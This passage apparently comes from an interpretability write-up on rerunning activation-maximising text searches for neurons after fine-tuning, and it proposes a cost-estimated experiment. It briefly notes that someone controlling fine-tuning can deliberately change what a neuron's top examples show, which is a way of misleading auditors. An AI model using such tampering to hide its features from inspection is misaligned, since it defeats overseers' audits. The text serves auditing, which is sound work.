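Rerunning the optimisation is practical for the units most likely to have changed: units whose old texts now activate them much less, units flagged by model diffing, and units in the deepest layers. Starting some runs from the old text might save time, but at least one run should start elsewhere in case the old text is now only a local maximum. An auditor should repeat the search regardless of the averages, because someone who controls the fine-tuning can deliberately change what a neuron's top examples show.

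None of the studies discussed here tested texts optimised for a base model's neurons or latents on a fine-tuned version of that model. A direct test would optimise texts for a few hundred neurons in both models, with several runs each, and compare how strongly the two sets of texts activate the neurons in the fine-tuned model. With 200 neurons and three runs per neuron in each model, the searches would take about 27 GPU-hours at 80 seconds per run. If the base model's texts produced activations close to those from the fine-tuned model's own texts, they could be reused without a second search. The spread between runs on the same model would provide a standard for judging whether the activations were close enough.
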